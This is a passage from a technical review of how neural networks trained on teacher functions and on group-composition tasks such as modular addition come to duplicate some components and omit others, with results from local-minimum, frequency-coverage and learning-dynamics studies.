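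They also tested whether the starting weights predict the outcome. For each run, they matched student units to teacher units as closely as possible and scored how well their directions and outgoing signs agreed. The score predicted successes and out-of-bounds failures better than chance, but not interior minima.

### Why the relative speed of the weights matters

If units leave the range of the data because their outgoing weights have the wrong sign, training should succeed more often when the sign can change before the bend has moved far. Sandbrink and colleagues tested this by making the outgoing weights learn ten times faster and the hidden biases ten times slower. This raised success rates for all three kinds of teacher, and the opposite change lowered them. Both effects came from changes in the number of out-of-bounds units.

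Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, did not raise the success rates. It smooths the gradient over recent steps and divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Neither rule is designed to slow the biases or speed up the outgoing weights, so a unit's bend can still move outside the range of the data before its outgoing weight has the right sign.

The traps that Huang and colleagues studied do not involve the edge of the data. In their experiments, training the outgoing weights too made almost no difference at equal width. With 17 units in each network, 13.24% of students succeeded, almost exactly the share with fixed outgoing weights. They did not try faster outgoing weights, but the comparison suggests that the remedy works mainly against out-of-bounds failures.

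### Exact copies in trained networks

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) report more direct evidence of copying. They trained networks with one to five hidden units and no biases to fit a complicated function of two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of the runs ended with at least two units whose incoming weights were equal. Such a network computes the same function as a narrower one. This showed in the losses, where networks of different widths stopped at identical values.

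Splitting a unit into two copies leaves the gradient at zero, but training stays at the resulting point only if the loss does not curve downward in any direction. In one network the researchers examined closely, this depended on how the copies shared the original outgoing weight. When both shares were positive, the network returned to the point after a small disturbance, but when one was negative, it moved away and reached a different minimum.

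The target in these experiments was not a teacher network, so there is no list of components to check for missing ones. Still, the copies took up units that could have helped lower the loss. The copies almost disappeared when the researchers added biases, which give each unit another way to change. Sandbrink and colleagues used biases, so exact copies may also be rare in their wider students, although the targets differ too much for a firm conclusion.

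Extra width removes some local minima of this kind but not others. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) proves that adding one or two units turns certain symmetric families of local minima into saddles. But *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher for which the loss has a local minimum above zero at every student width from three upward. The teacher has two inputs and three ReLU units, which point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees and have outgoing weights of 1. The proof has been checked by computer.

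The construction starts from a local minimum that traps a three-unit student and splits one of the student's units into as many copies as required. Zimmermann and colleagues show that, for a suitably chosen unit, the result is still a local minimum. This is compatible with the proof by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, which guarantees a way out of the minimum for at least one choice of unit, but not for every choice.

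A student with 100 units can therefore get stuck with only three distinct directions among its units. These cannot all match the teacher's directions, because if they did, adjusting only the outgoing weights would bring the loss to zero. So 97 units duplicate another unit's direction, and at least one component has no matching unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a general limit for ReLU networks with two inputs and no biases. When the gradient is zero and all the student's outgoing weights are positive, the student has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. With a three-unit teacher, the student has at most six directions, however wide it is.

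Adding a trainable linear connection from the inputs directly to the output removes these traps. The connection can correct errors in the linear part of the output, so the hidden units no longer have to compensate for them. The result applies when the teacher has positive outgoing weights and its directions lie in one plane. In that case, a student with this connection and at least as many units as the teacher has no local minimum with loss above zero where all its outgoing weights are non-negative. These theorems describe which minima exist but don't establish how often training reaches them.

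### Pairs that only look like copies

Two units with nearly equal incoming weights are not always redundant. Suppose a network with one input has two units with incoming weights 1.01 and 0.99 and outgoing weights 50 and −50. Together they contribute

50 [σ(1.01x) − σ(0.99x)] ≈ x σ′(x),

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The inputs to the two units differ by 0.02x, so their outputs differ by about 0.02x times the slope, and the outgoing weights multiply this difference by 50. Neither unit could produce the function x σ′(x) alone. Anyone who took the pair for copies and merged them would add the outgoing weights, get zero, and remove the whole contribution.

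Martinelli and colleagues found that training often produces such pairs. As training continues, the incoming weights of the two units move closer together while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions. With several inputs, the pair approaches

c σ(w·x) + a (Δ·x) σ′(w·x).

Here w is the shared incoming weight vector, Δ is the direction in which the two units still differ, c is the sum of their outgoing weights, and a is half the product of the distance between their incoming weights and the difference between their outgoing weights. The second term is a gated linear unit, which is a linear function of the inputs, Δ·x, multiplied by a gate, σ′(w·x), that also depends on the inputs. The loss keeps falling along this path, but more and more slowly, and the outgoing weights grow without limit. The researchers call the path a channel to infinity.

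Researchers trained 4,420 networks, all with biases, from random starting weights. They counted a network as in a channel if its weights were very large, at least two of its units pointed in almost the same direction, and more than 90% of its remaining movement involved the weights of those units. Channels appeared for every target they tried, and more often for rougher targets. Networks in channels had final losses similar to those at ordinary minima, so the loss cannot be used to tell which kind of solution training has found.

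The lowest possible loss can lie at the infinite end of a channel. This was the case in one example, where two units without biases, with the error function as their activation, were trained to fit a curve with a small wiggle at its centre. Standard training methods entered the channel but stalled near its beginning, where the pair already approximated the gated linear unit.

Counting copies therefore requires checking the outgoing weights as well as the incoming ones. This also applies to the two-unit traps of Sandbrink and colleagues, in which both student units align with one teacher unit. Alignment alone does not show whether the second unit adds anything to the first.

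### Students with too few units

A student with fewer units than its teacher cannot give each component its own unit. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) asked what training does instead. A student unit could match one component exactly or approximate the sum of several. The researchers call the first option copying, but they do not mean copying in the sense used above, where one student unit duplicates another.

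Their teacher has k units with orthonormal incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1, and the student has n units, with n smaller than k. The inputs are Gaussian, and the activation function is the error function, σ(z) = erf(z/√2). In a copy-average solution, the teacher's units are divided into groups and each student unit fits one group as well as a single unit can. Because the activation function is odd and the groups are perpendicular to one another, units for different groups do not interact. The total loss is then the sum of the losses for the groups. Şimşek and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero at every such solution, and that the lowest loss for a group of m components is

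L(m) = (2/π) [m arcsin(1/2) − m² arcsin(1/(2m))].

A group of one (m = 1) has zero loss because one unit can match one component exactly. For larger groups, uneven divisions give a lower loss than even ones. When a two-unit student fits a 20-unit teacher, two groups of ten give a loss of 2L(10), or about 0.298, whereas groups of one and 19 give L(19), or about 0.285. In general, the best copy-average solution has n − 1 units that each match one component and one unit that averages the rest.

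For example, when a student has eight units and its teacher has 20, seven student units match seven components, and the eighth averages the other 13. The loss is L(13), or about 0.194. Each component has a variance of 1/3, so the teacher's total variance is 20/3, and the student leaves 2.9% of it unexplained. If the eighth unit instead matched one more component exactly and the other 12 were absent, the loss would be 12/3 = 4, or 60% of the variance.

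The averaging unit does so well because the error function is close to a straight line near zero, and a linear function explains about 95% of the variance of each component. The unit's incoming weight vector has length 0.2, which keeps its inputs small and its response almost linear. Its outgoing weight of 13 scales the response back up. The unit captures nearly all of the linear part of 13 components but almost none of their nonlinear part.

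Şimşek and colleagues then trained students of various sizes from 20 random starts each. The outcome depended on the ratio of student width to teacher width:

| Student width divided by teacher width | Where training ended |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | Every run reached the best copy-average solution |
| About 0.46 to 0.6 | Some runs reached that solution; in others, each unit approximately matched a different component |
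| Above about 0.6 | In every run, each unit approximately matched a different component |

Giving each unit its own component yields a lower loss than the best copy-average solution only when the ratio exceeds about 0.75. Every run between 0.6 and 0.75 therefore ended at the worse of the two solutions, so agreement among seeds does not show that training has found the best available fit.

Identical losses also don't show that the seeds have learned the same components. In the example with eight and 20 units, there are 77,520 ways to choose the seven components that receive their own units, and all of them give the same loss. Each choice is equally likely because the teacher's components are interchangeable and the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Two seeds with identical losses will therefore almost always have matched different sets of components.

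The exact results depend on using the error function as the activation and on a teacher whose components are perpendicular and equally important. With ReLU, training reached similar arrangements, but the units that matched single components did so only approximately. The averaging unit also responded slightly to components that other units had matched.

An averaging unit hides missing components differently from a copy. When a copy takes the place of a missing component, a search for units with the same direction can find the copy, and in the simplest case no unit responds to the missing component. The eight-unit student has no repeated directions for such a search to find. A search for components that no unit responds to would also find none, because the averaging unit has a correlation of about 0.28 with the direction of each of the 13 components it averages. The student nevertheless represents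 only seven of the 20 components individually.

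## The view that a network needs only some of the components

In the teacher-student experiments, a missing component raises the loss because no other component carries the same information. In other tasks, several components each carry enough information to identify the right answer, so a network can omit most of them and make no mistakes. Similarly, an image classifier can be right using only some of the available cues. The clearest examples are small networks that learn to add modulo p or to combine permutations, two tasks whose components can be listed completely using mathematics.

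### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p, like a clock with p hours. For example, 100 + 20 equals 7 modulo 113. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and computes a score for every answer c from 0 to p − 1. Its answer is the c with the highest score. We assume for now that p is prime.

A frequency k is a way of placing the p numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same arrangement, so there are 56 different frequencies when p = 113. A network can add with a single frequency in three steps:

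1. It converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. Its hidden units combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, 2πk(a + b)/p. Since cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, this step requires multiplication, which the curved activation function makes possible.
3. For every c, it computes the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) as a weighted sum of the results of step 2.

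The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Because p is prime, every other c gives an angle that is not a whole number of turns and scores less than 1. This is true for every k from 1 to p − 1, as Morwani, Edelman and colleagues note in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). So any one of the 56 frequencies is enough to rank the correct answer first.

### What more frequencies add

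With one frequency, however, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. The two wrong answers one step away on the circle score cos(2π/113), so the gap is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. The gap is the same whichever of the 56 frequencies is used, because changing k only rearranges the numbers among the same 113 positions.

The size of the gap matters because these networks are usually trained on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Each answer's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values over all answers. A tiny gap can give a low loss only if large weights multiply all the scores.

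Different frequencies place different wrong answers next to the correct one, so adding their scores widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) examines an example, a one-layer transformer whose algorithm Nanda and colleagues had worked out in 2023. Transformers are the type of network used in language models. This one was trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It relies on five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), yet it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, with a mean cross-entropy of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

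Suppose each of the five frequencies contributes its cosine with a coefficient of 1. The correct answer then scores 5. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 above and 16 below the correct one, score about 2.59, so the gap is about 2.41. With all 56 frequencies, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −1/2.

The table compares the three cases. Its last column gives the sum of the coefficients that would be needed for a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ if the scores had exactly this form and all frequencies had equal coefficients.

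| Frequencies used | Gap with coefficients of 1 | Total coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0015 | about 10,300 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 2.41 | about 34 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | about 20 |

Going from one frequency to five divides this measure of what a low loss requires by about 300, while adding the other 51 reduces it by less than half. This helps explain why a network with only a few frequencies can do so well.

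An exact indicator, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, needs every frequency. There is only one way to write it as a constant plus a sum of frequencies, and all 56 frequencies appear in that sum with the same coefficient. Each accounts for 1/56 of the indicator's variance, so five frequencies can explain at most 9%. A five-frequency network would therefore score badly on squared loss against the indicator, even though it gives no wrong answers. It lacks the indicator's other 51 frequencies but does not need them to choose the correct answer.

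### Units that share a frequency

Hidden units with the same frequency can differ in phase, the angle at which a unit's cosine pattern starts, so they are not necessarily copies of one another. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU units on all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each unit ended with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies, with an average of about 46 units per frequency. The units that shared a frequency had different phases.

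The researchers explained the role of the phases using the activation function σ(z) = z², which is easier to analyse. Replacing ReLU with this function after training left every answer correct. With the same incoming weights for both numbers, a unit with frequency k and phase φ adds to the score of c an amount proportional to

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) × [cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + 2 cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) + cos(2πk(a + b + c)/p + 4φ)].

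The first term in the brackets is the score the network needs. The other two are errors that depend on φ and cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Three units with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to cancel them. A search for copies should therefore compare phases as well as frequencies. Most of the 46 units are still redundant, even if few are exact copies.

The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel. For p = 113 it falls as low as 0.0002 for some pairs a and b, which would shrink the gap from a single frequency to about 0.0000003. Different frequencies weaken different pairs, which is a second reason to use several in this architecture. Even with all frequencies equally represented, the scores are not an exact indicator, because they also have peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b that are half as high as the peak at the correct answer. The result, which He and colleagues call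 a flawed indicator, still ranks the correct answer first.

### From frequencies to irreducible representations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the account of modular addition to other finite groups. They found that different networks can solve the same task with different subsets of its components. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. S5, for example, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements gives another, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

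A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into the same pattern of smaller blocks. For addition modulo p, each frequency gives one irreducible representation, whose matrices are 2 × 2 rotations. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The trivial representation, one of the two of size 1, assigns 1 to every element, so it carries no information.

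Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm follows the same three steps as before. Here ρ(a) is the matrix for element a, and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

1. The network converts a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its hidden units multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For every candidate c, it computes the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

When c = ab, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the score from a single frequency.

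Not every representation can identify the answer alone. The sign representation of S5 assigns 1 to rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, so it can only narrow 120 candidates to 60. In the standard representation, which has 4 × 4 matrices, the trace is one less than the number of objects left in place. The trace is 4 for the correct answer and at most 2 for any other, so this representation can identify the answer alone, with a gap of 2. Adding half of the sign representation's score increases the gap to 3.

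In general, a subset of representations is sufficient if the identity is the only group element that all of them map to the identity matrix. A subset can fail this condition when the group is addition modulo a composite number. Modulo 118, for example, every even frequency places c and c + 59 at the same point, so a network with only even frequencies could not distinguish them.

### One algorithm with different components

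In their main experiment, Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden ReLU units on S5. They found the sign and standard representations but none of the other four nontrivial ones. These two representations explain 84.8% of the variance of the network's scores. Of the hidden units, 119 belong to the standard representation, 7 belong to the sign representation, and 2 are always off.

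The researchers then removed parts of the network's computation. The loss, originally 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, fell by 70% when they kept only the part of the scores that the two representations explain, so the rest was not contributing to correct answers. Removing the standard representation's product ρ(ab) from the hidden units raised the loss to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the sign representation's product raised the loss only to 0.0009. The network therefore needs the standard representation to answer correctly, and the sign representation makes its answers more certain.

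Other seeds gave other subsets. Over 50 seeds, the sign and standard representations appeared most often. The second representation of size 4 and the two of size 5 appeared less often, and the one of size 6 never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. The researchers also trained networks on seven groups, including addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, with four seeds for each. All the networks used the three-step algorithm, but they differed in which representations they used. Transformers used fewer representations than networks with one hidden layer, although they had more parameters.

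Chughtai and colleagues describe these results using two kinds of universality. Weak universality means that trained networks follow common principles, here a single family of algorithms, while the particular features in each network are somewhat arbitrary. Strong universality means that the same features and mechanisms arise in every network trained in a similar way. The results support weak universality and count against strong universality. So a list of the representations in one network does not show which ones a network trained from another seed has learned, even if both networks are always right.

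The choice of representations was not completely random. Networks usually learned the sign representation first, and smaller representations tended to appear more often. Size alone cannot explain the pattern, because the second representation of size 4 appeared less often than the standard representation, which is also of size 4. This was so although the second representation has a larger gap by itself (3, compared with 2) and performs better for the same total size of the weights.

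### When random starts cover every frequency

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) gives conditions under which no frequency is missing. It studies networks with one hidden layer and the activation function z², trained on every possible pair. It proves that, from almost every random start, each hidden unit converges to one irreducible representation and its mirror image. For commutative groups (those where order does not matter) with an odd number of elements, it also proves that a unit is equally likely to converge to any nontrivial representation. As the number of units grows without limit, the units spread evenly over all these representations.

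For a finite network, we can treat each unit as an independent random draw from the 56 frequencies. The expected number of frequencies without a unit is then 56 × (55/56)ᵐ for m units, which gives about 20 missing frequencies with 56 units, 5.6 with 128, and 0.006 with 512. A network with just enough units to cover every frequency would therefore usually miss many and repeat many others by chance. The estimate is optimistic because one unit is not enough to cancel the phase errors at its frequency.

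The proof of an even spread does not extend to groups where the order of combining elements matters. In an experiment on S4, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, larger representations ended up with more units than smaller ones. He and colleagues attribute this to the random start, which gives larger representations more initial weight.

Full coverage also follows from an argument about the best possible network rather than the course of training. Morwani and colleagues define the margin as the smallest gap over all input pairs for a fixed total size of the weights. They prove that if a network has at least 4(p − 1) units (448 for p = 113) with the activation function z², every solution with the largest margin has at least one unit for each frequency. As the penalty on large weights approaches zero, the margin of the best network under that penalty approaches the maximum.

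Some networks also fit every pair without being organised by frequency, but their margins are smaller. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports a similar advantage for full coverage in experiments, where it gave the largest gap for a fixed number of units. Omitting frequencies therefore reduces the margin even when every answer is correct.

Morwani and colleagues assume that the network sees all the pairs and has the required width. They also measure the size of the weights differently from ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU unit trained without weight decay need not settle on one frequency.

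### A predictable order of learning

Networks can also acquire representations in a fixed order. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that start from extremely small weights and train on squared loss. They show that such networks learn one representation at a time, with long plateaus in the loss between sudden drops. When the network combines two elements, it next learns whichever remaining representation has the highest value of

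s³ / √(Cn).

Here, s measures how strongly the representation appears in the vector that encodes the group's elements, n is the size of its matrices, and C is 1 if the representation is real and 2 if it is complex. Marchetti and colleagues present this as a form of strong universality, because smaller representations come first when all the strengths are equal. They suggest that the order was hard to detect in earlier experiments because they combined only two elements. A representation of size 4 has half the value of one of size 1 when the network combines two elements, but only 1/16 when it combines five.

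The formula does not fully determine which representations the networks of Chughtai and colleagues should learn. It correctly puts the sign representation of S5 first, but when every element has its own input, the two representations of size 4 tie, as do the two of size 5. For addition modulo 113, all 56 frequencies tie. The theorem assumes there are no ties, so the random seed could still determine which of the tied representations a network learns.

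It also doesn't contradict the experiment on S4. He and colleagues counted how many units settled on each representation, whereas Marchetti and colleagues ask which representation the network learns first. A network can learn a representation first and still end up with few units for it.

The choice of loss affects how many representations a network eventually learns. With squared loss, learning each representation in the target lowers the loss, so training pushes a wide enough network to learn them all. For addition modulo 113 with the activation function z², Marchetti and colleagues show that 336 units are enough for an exact fit. They found that networks with somewhat too few units for an exact fit could still perform well through partial solutions.

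### Weight decay, learning rules and the share of data

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which can eliminate units that a random start would otherwise have assigned to a frequency. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show how this works early in training. Each unit has three sets of weights, two for the inputs and one for the output. Suppose all three have the same strength r at some frequency and their phases are aligned. Their equations then reduce to

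rate of change of r = C r² − λr,

where λ is the weight decay and C, here, is a constant set by the data and the activation function. If r starts above λ/C, it grows, and if it starts below, it shrinks toward zero.

In the experiments, most units shrank to almost nothing, and those that grew had one dominant frequency. The networks trained on 80% of the pairs, with a tenth of the training labels random. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels and got every unseen pair wrong. With a weight decay of 0.0001 it answered almost all unseen pairs correctly, but with 0.001 it failed to train. If the surviving units are roughly a random sample, eliminating most units should leave more frequencies uncovered. If only 128 of a network's 512 units survived, it would be missing five or six of the 56 frequencies on average, compared with almost none if all 512 survived.

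The training method affects how many units remain in use. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained ReLU networks on 60% of the pairs modulo 31, for which there are 15 frequencies. With Adam and weight decay, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of 154 of its 256 units, judging by the sizes of their outgoing weights. Rescaling the gradients to be the same size for every unit in the layer raised this number to 254 but lowered test accuracy from 99.8% to 97.6%. Adjusting only the weight decay of each unit had the same effect on the number of units used. A unit therefore remains in use when its gradient is large enough relative to its weight decay.

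The number of frequencies also changed, but less dramatically. Sager and colleagues ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer and deleted the weaker ones. With only the six strongest frequencies, the ordinary network answered 86% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the network with equalised gradients. So the network with equalised gradients depended on more frequencies, although both used the same kind of algorithm.

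In deep feedback control, a controller pushes the outputs toward the labels, and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. Networks trained this way needed an average of 9.3 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, compared with 6.7 for networks trained with Adam.

| Network | p | Share of pairs seen | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 hidden units, He and colleagues | 23 | 100% | 11 of 11 present |
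| Transformer, Fuentes and colleagues | 113 | 30% | 5 of 56 key |
| Adam, Sager and colleagues | 31 | 60% | 6.7 of 15 needed |
| Deep feedback control, Sager and colleagues | 31 | 60% | 9.3 of 15 needed |

These counts are not strictly comparable, since a network can contain a frequency that it doesn't need for most answers. The networks also differ in several ways. The one with full coverage had many units for each frequency and was trained on every pair, whereas the transformer was trained on less than a third of the pairs, with strong weight decay.

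The evidence is strongest for the training method, because Sager and colleagues changed it while keeping the data and starting weights the same. The evidence for width comes mainly from theorems that assume the network sees every pair, and He and colleagues leave open what happens when it sees only some. The effect of partial data is also hard to separate from that of weight decay. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network that saw only some of the pairs needed weight decay to answer the rest correctly, and weight decay also eliminated most of its units.

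## Why training copies one component and leaves out another

Gradient descent does not assign hidden units to components. Each unit starts from random weights and moves in whatever direction lowers the loss at that moment, even if other units are already moving the same way. Which components are copied or left out therefore depends partly on chance, but also on how strong each component is and how hard it is to move a copy once it has settled. These factors act at different stages of training, and all of them can affect the same network.

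### Chance at the start

Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for the 56 frequencies, that each of m units settles on one of k equally likely components, independently of the others. All the units miss a given component with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵐ, so the average number of missing components is

k(1 − 1/k)ᵐ.

For ten components, this gives:

| Units | Average missing components | Average copies | Seeds with a complete fit |
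|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 21% |
| 40 | 0.15 | 30.1 | 86% |

With ten units, exactly three components are missing in 36% of seeds and exactly four in 35%. Seeds A and B, each with three copies and three missing components, would be typical.

The count changes if each component instead goes to the unit that starts closest to it. Any two components then share a unit with probability 1/m, so k(k − 1)/(2m) pairs collide on average. For ten components, that is 4.5 pairs with ten units and 1.1 pairs with 40. Extra width reduces these collisions much more slowly than it reduces the missing components in the table. A collision also has a different result, because one unit may end up responding to both components.

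Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, proved that a wide enough student can learn every component when its units move independently. Their target is a sum of M polynomials, each of which depends on one direction in the input space, and the directions are almost perpendicular. They first train the incoming weights with a loss that ignores how the units' outputs combine, so no unit affects another. Then they fit the outgoing weights. If the components are equally strong, a width of about M^1.5/ε is enough for an average error of at most ε, apart from logarithmic factors. This is more than chance alone requires, since about M ln M units leave an average of one component missing. But the student's activation function need not have the same shape as the target's polynomials, so fitting each polynomial may take several units.

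In ordinary training, units affect one another. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) measured this effect in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*. They took starting weights from which a four-unit student had matched a four-unit teacher, added a fifth unit with random weights, and trained the larger student. It matched the teacher in only about 65% of runs. If the fifth unit had not affected the original four, they would have matched the teacher every time. The fifth unit must also reach a state where it adds no error, and until then it changes the error used to train the other four.

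The same experiments count against the popular "lottery ticket" explanation of why width helps, in which a wide network succeeds if any of the small networks inside it has a lucky start. An eight-unit student contains 70 groups of four units. If each group failed 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 70 would fail in only 0.06% of runs. Martinelli and colleagues found that the failure rate falls far more slowly with width than it would if the groups were independent. They also tried two more modest estimates, one treating only groups with no unit in common as independent, and the other treating each unit as an independent draw, as in the table above. The measured failure rates lay between the two, so independent draws are a useful rough guide even though the units interact.

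### Competition inside a unit

The calculation above assumes that each unit settles on a single component. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He and colleagues explain why this happens for addition modulo p. A unit's random starting weights contain every frequency, each with its own strength and phase. For one frequency in one unit, let α be its strength in the incoming weights and β its strength in the outgoing weights. Let D be the phase mismatch, which is twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. With the activation function z², and as long as all the weights are small, the rates of change are approximately

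- for α: 2p αβ cos D
- for β: p α² cos D
- for D: −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

When the phases are well matched, cos D is close to 1 and both strengths grow, while the mismatch normally shrinks. He and colleagues use these equations to derive how the growth and the shrinkage are related. If α and β start equal, sin D has fallen to one fourteenth of its starting value by the time β has doubled, so a mismatch of 60 degrees has shrunk to about 3.5 degrees.

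No other frequency appears in these equations, so the frequencies compete only by how fast they grow. Suppose the phases match and α = √2 β. Then β grows at the rate 2pβ², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only elevenfold by the time the formula for the stronger one reaches infinity. Real growth slows before that, because the outputs become large and the loss falls, but by then the stronger frequency dominates the unit. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that frequencies are the right components to look for.

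He and colleagues proved their result for frequencies that start with equal strength. In that case, the frequency with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. For unequal strengths, they relied on simulations, in which a larger starting strength and a smaller mismatch both helped a frequency dominate. With ReLU, the separation is less clean. A unit that starts with a single frequency also picks up weak traces of that frequency's multiples.

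This competition determines which frequency a unit represents, but it does not steer the unit away from frequencies that other units already have. The network of 512 units covered all 11 frequencies modulo 23, but this is not evidence of such steering. Independent choices would leave an average of 11 × (10/11)⁵¹² frequencies missing, which is less than 10⁻¹⁹, so full coverage is expected by chance at this width. A network with 11 units would be more informative, since independent choices would leave 3.9 frequencies missing on average.

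A unit can also fail to settle on any frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* constructs starting weights with which a single ReLU unit responds to only one pair of inputs, (0, 0). The unit's outgoing weights favour the wrong answers, so gradient descent lowers its response to that pair. After a finite time the response reaches zero and the unit is dead. Its weights then have one value at the input 0 and another at every other input. Such a spike contains all (p − 1)/2 frequencies equally, so each accounts for 2/(p − 1) of the variation in the weights, or one eleventh when p = 23.

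In a second construction, the unit stays active forever and memorises the answer to one pair. Its weights grow without limit, but their direction again approaches an even mixture of all frequencies. Each outcome occurs for a whole region of starting weights, so it has a nonzero probability under random Gaussian initialisation. That probability may be tiny, because the unit must start out inactive on almost every pair. The constructions depend on ReLU outputting exactly zero for negative inputs and on training without weight decay, and they do not cover softplus or Adam.

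These results show that the m in the coverage formula should count only the units that settle on a component. If 20 of 40 units die or memorise single examples, the average number of missing components out of ten rises from 0.15 to 1.2. The results do not contradict He and colleagues, whose theory describes small weights and a different activation function.

### Strong components first

Components usually differ in strength, and stronger ones attract more units. In the ten-component example, component j has coefficient c_j = 1/j. A unit with a positive outgoing weight and an incoming weight vector w of fixed length has overlap κ_j = w·v_j with component j. If the units do not interact, the pull toward v_j is proportional to c_j κ_j², because h is a cubic Hermite polynomial. The ratio κ_i/κ_j then grows whenever c_i κ_i is larger than c_j κ_j, so the unit turns toward the component with the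 largest product of coefficient and starting overlap.

At a random start, all ten overlaps have the same distribution, so a weak component needs an unusually large overlap to attract a unit. Component 1 attracts about 36% of units and component 10 about 1.7%. With 40 units, component 10 is missing in about half of all seeds. If all ten components were equally likely to attract a unit, it would be missing in 1.5% of seeds.

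The same effect appears in the theorem of Oko and colleagues. Let p now be the lowest degree in the Hermite expansion of the components (3 for the cubic h), and let r be the ratio between the largest and smallest coefficients of that degree. The sufficient width is then about M^(C + 1/2)/ε, with C = r^(2/(p − 2)). For p = 3, equally strong components give C = 1, but a ratio of 2 gives C = 4 and a width that grows as M^4.5. The factor M^C arises because the weakest component attracts a unit only if their overlap is about r^(1/(p − 2)) times the unit's largest overlap with any other component. The chance of such a large Gaussian overlap is roughly M^(−C), so it takes about M^C units to make one likely.

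*Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2020) gives a different argument for the same order. It studies ReLU students at least as wide as their teachers and assumes that the gradient is zero on each training input individually. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient signal reaching an active student unit is a weighted sum of the outputs of all teacher and student units. As in the zero-loss argument for ReLU, bends in different places cannot cancel, so under mild conditions every teacher unit must have at least one matching student unit.

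In practice the gradient is small but not zero. Each unmatched teacher unit adds a term to it proportional to the unit's outgoing weight, so a unit with an outgoing weight of 1 adds ten times as much as one with a weight of 0.1. As the gradient shrinks during training, we can therefore rule out unmatched units with large weights first, and those with small weights only later. Tian concludes that student units match the teacher units with large outgoing weights first, and reports that experiments on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, support the theory.

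Training can stop before the student network matches the teacher, because gradient descent stops when the average gradient is zero. At the minima that Sandbrink and colleagues found, where two student units share one teacher unit, the nonzero gradients on individual inputs cancel in the average.

Strong components explain why many units gather in one place. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, describes what happens to them next, in ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. Units that respond to similar inputs turn toward a shared target direction. Let a be the product of the lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors, and δ the angle that remains between its incoming weights and the target. Shortly before the loss drops,

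rate of change of a = λ G cos(δ) a,

where λ is the learning rate and G measures how much error remains on the inputs that activate the unit. Growth is exponential, and a unit closer to the target grows faster. If one unit is 20 degrees away and another 60 degrees, the second grows only about 40-fold while the first grows 1,000-fold. The large unit then removes most of the error, G falls for every unit with that target, and the others stay small.

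G is larger for groups of units whose inputs are larger or more numerous, so these groups learn first. Pinson trained a network on four clusters of points at different distances from the origin, and the loss fell in four steps. A component can therefore be missing midway through training just because its group learns slowly.

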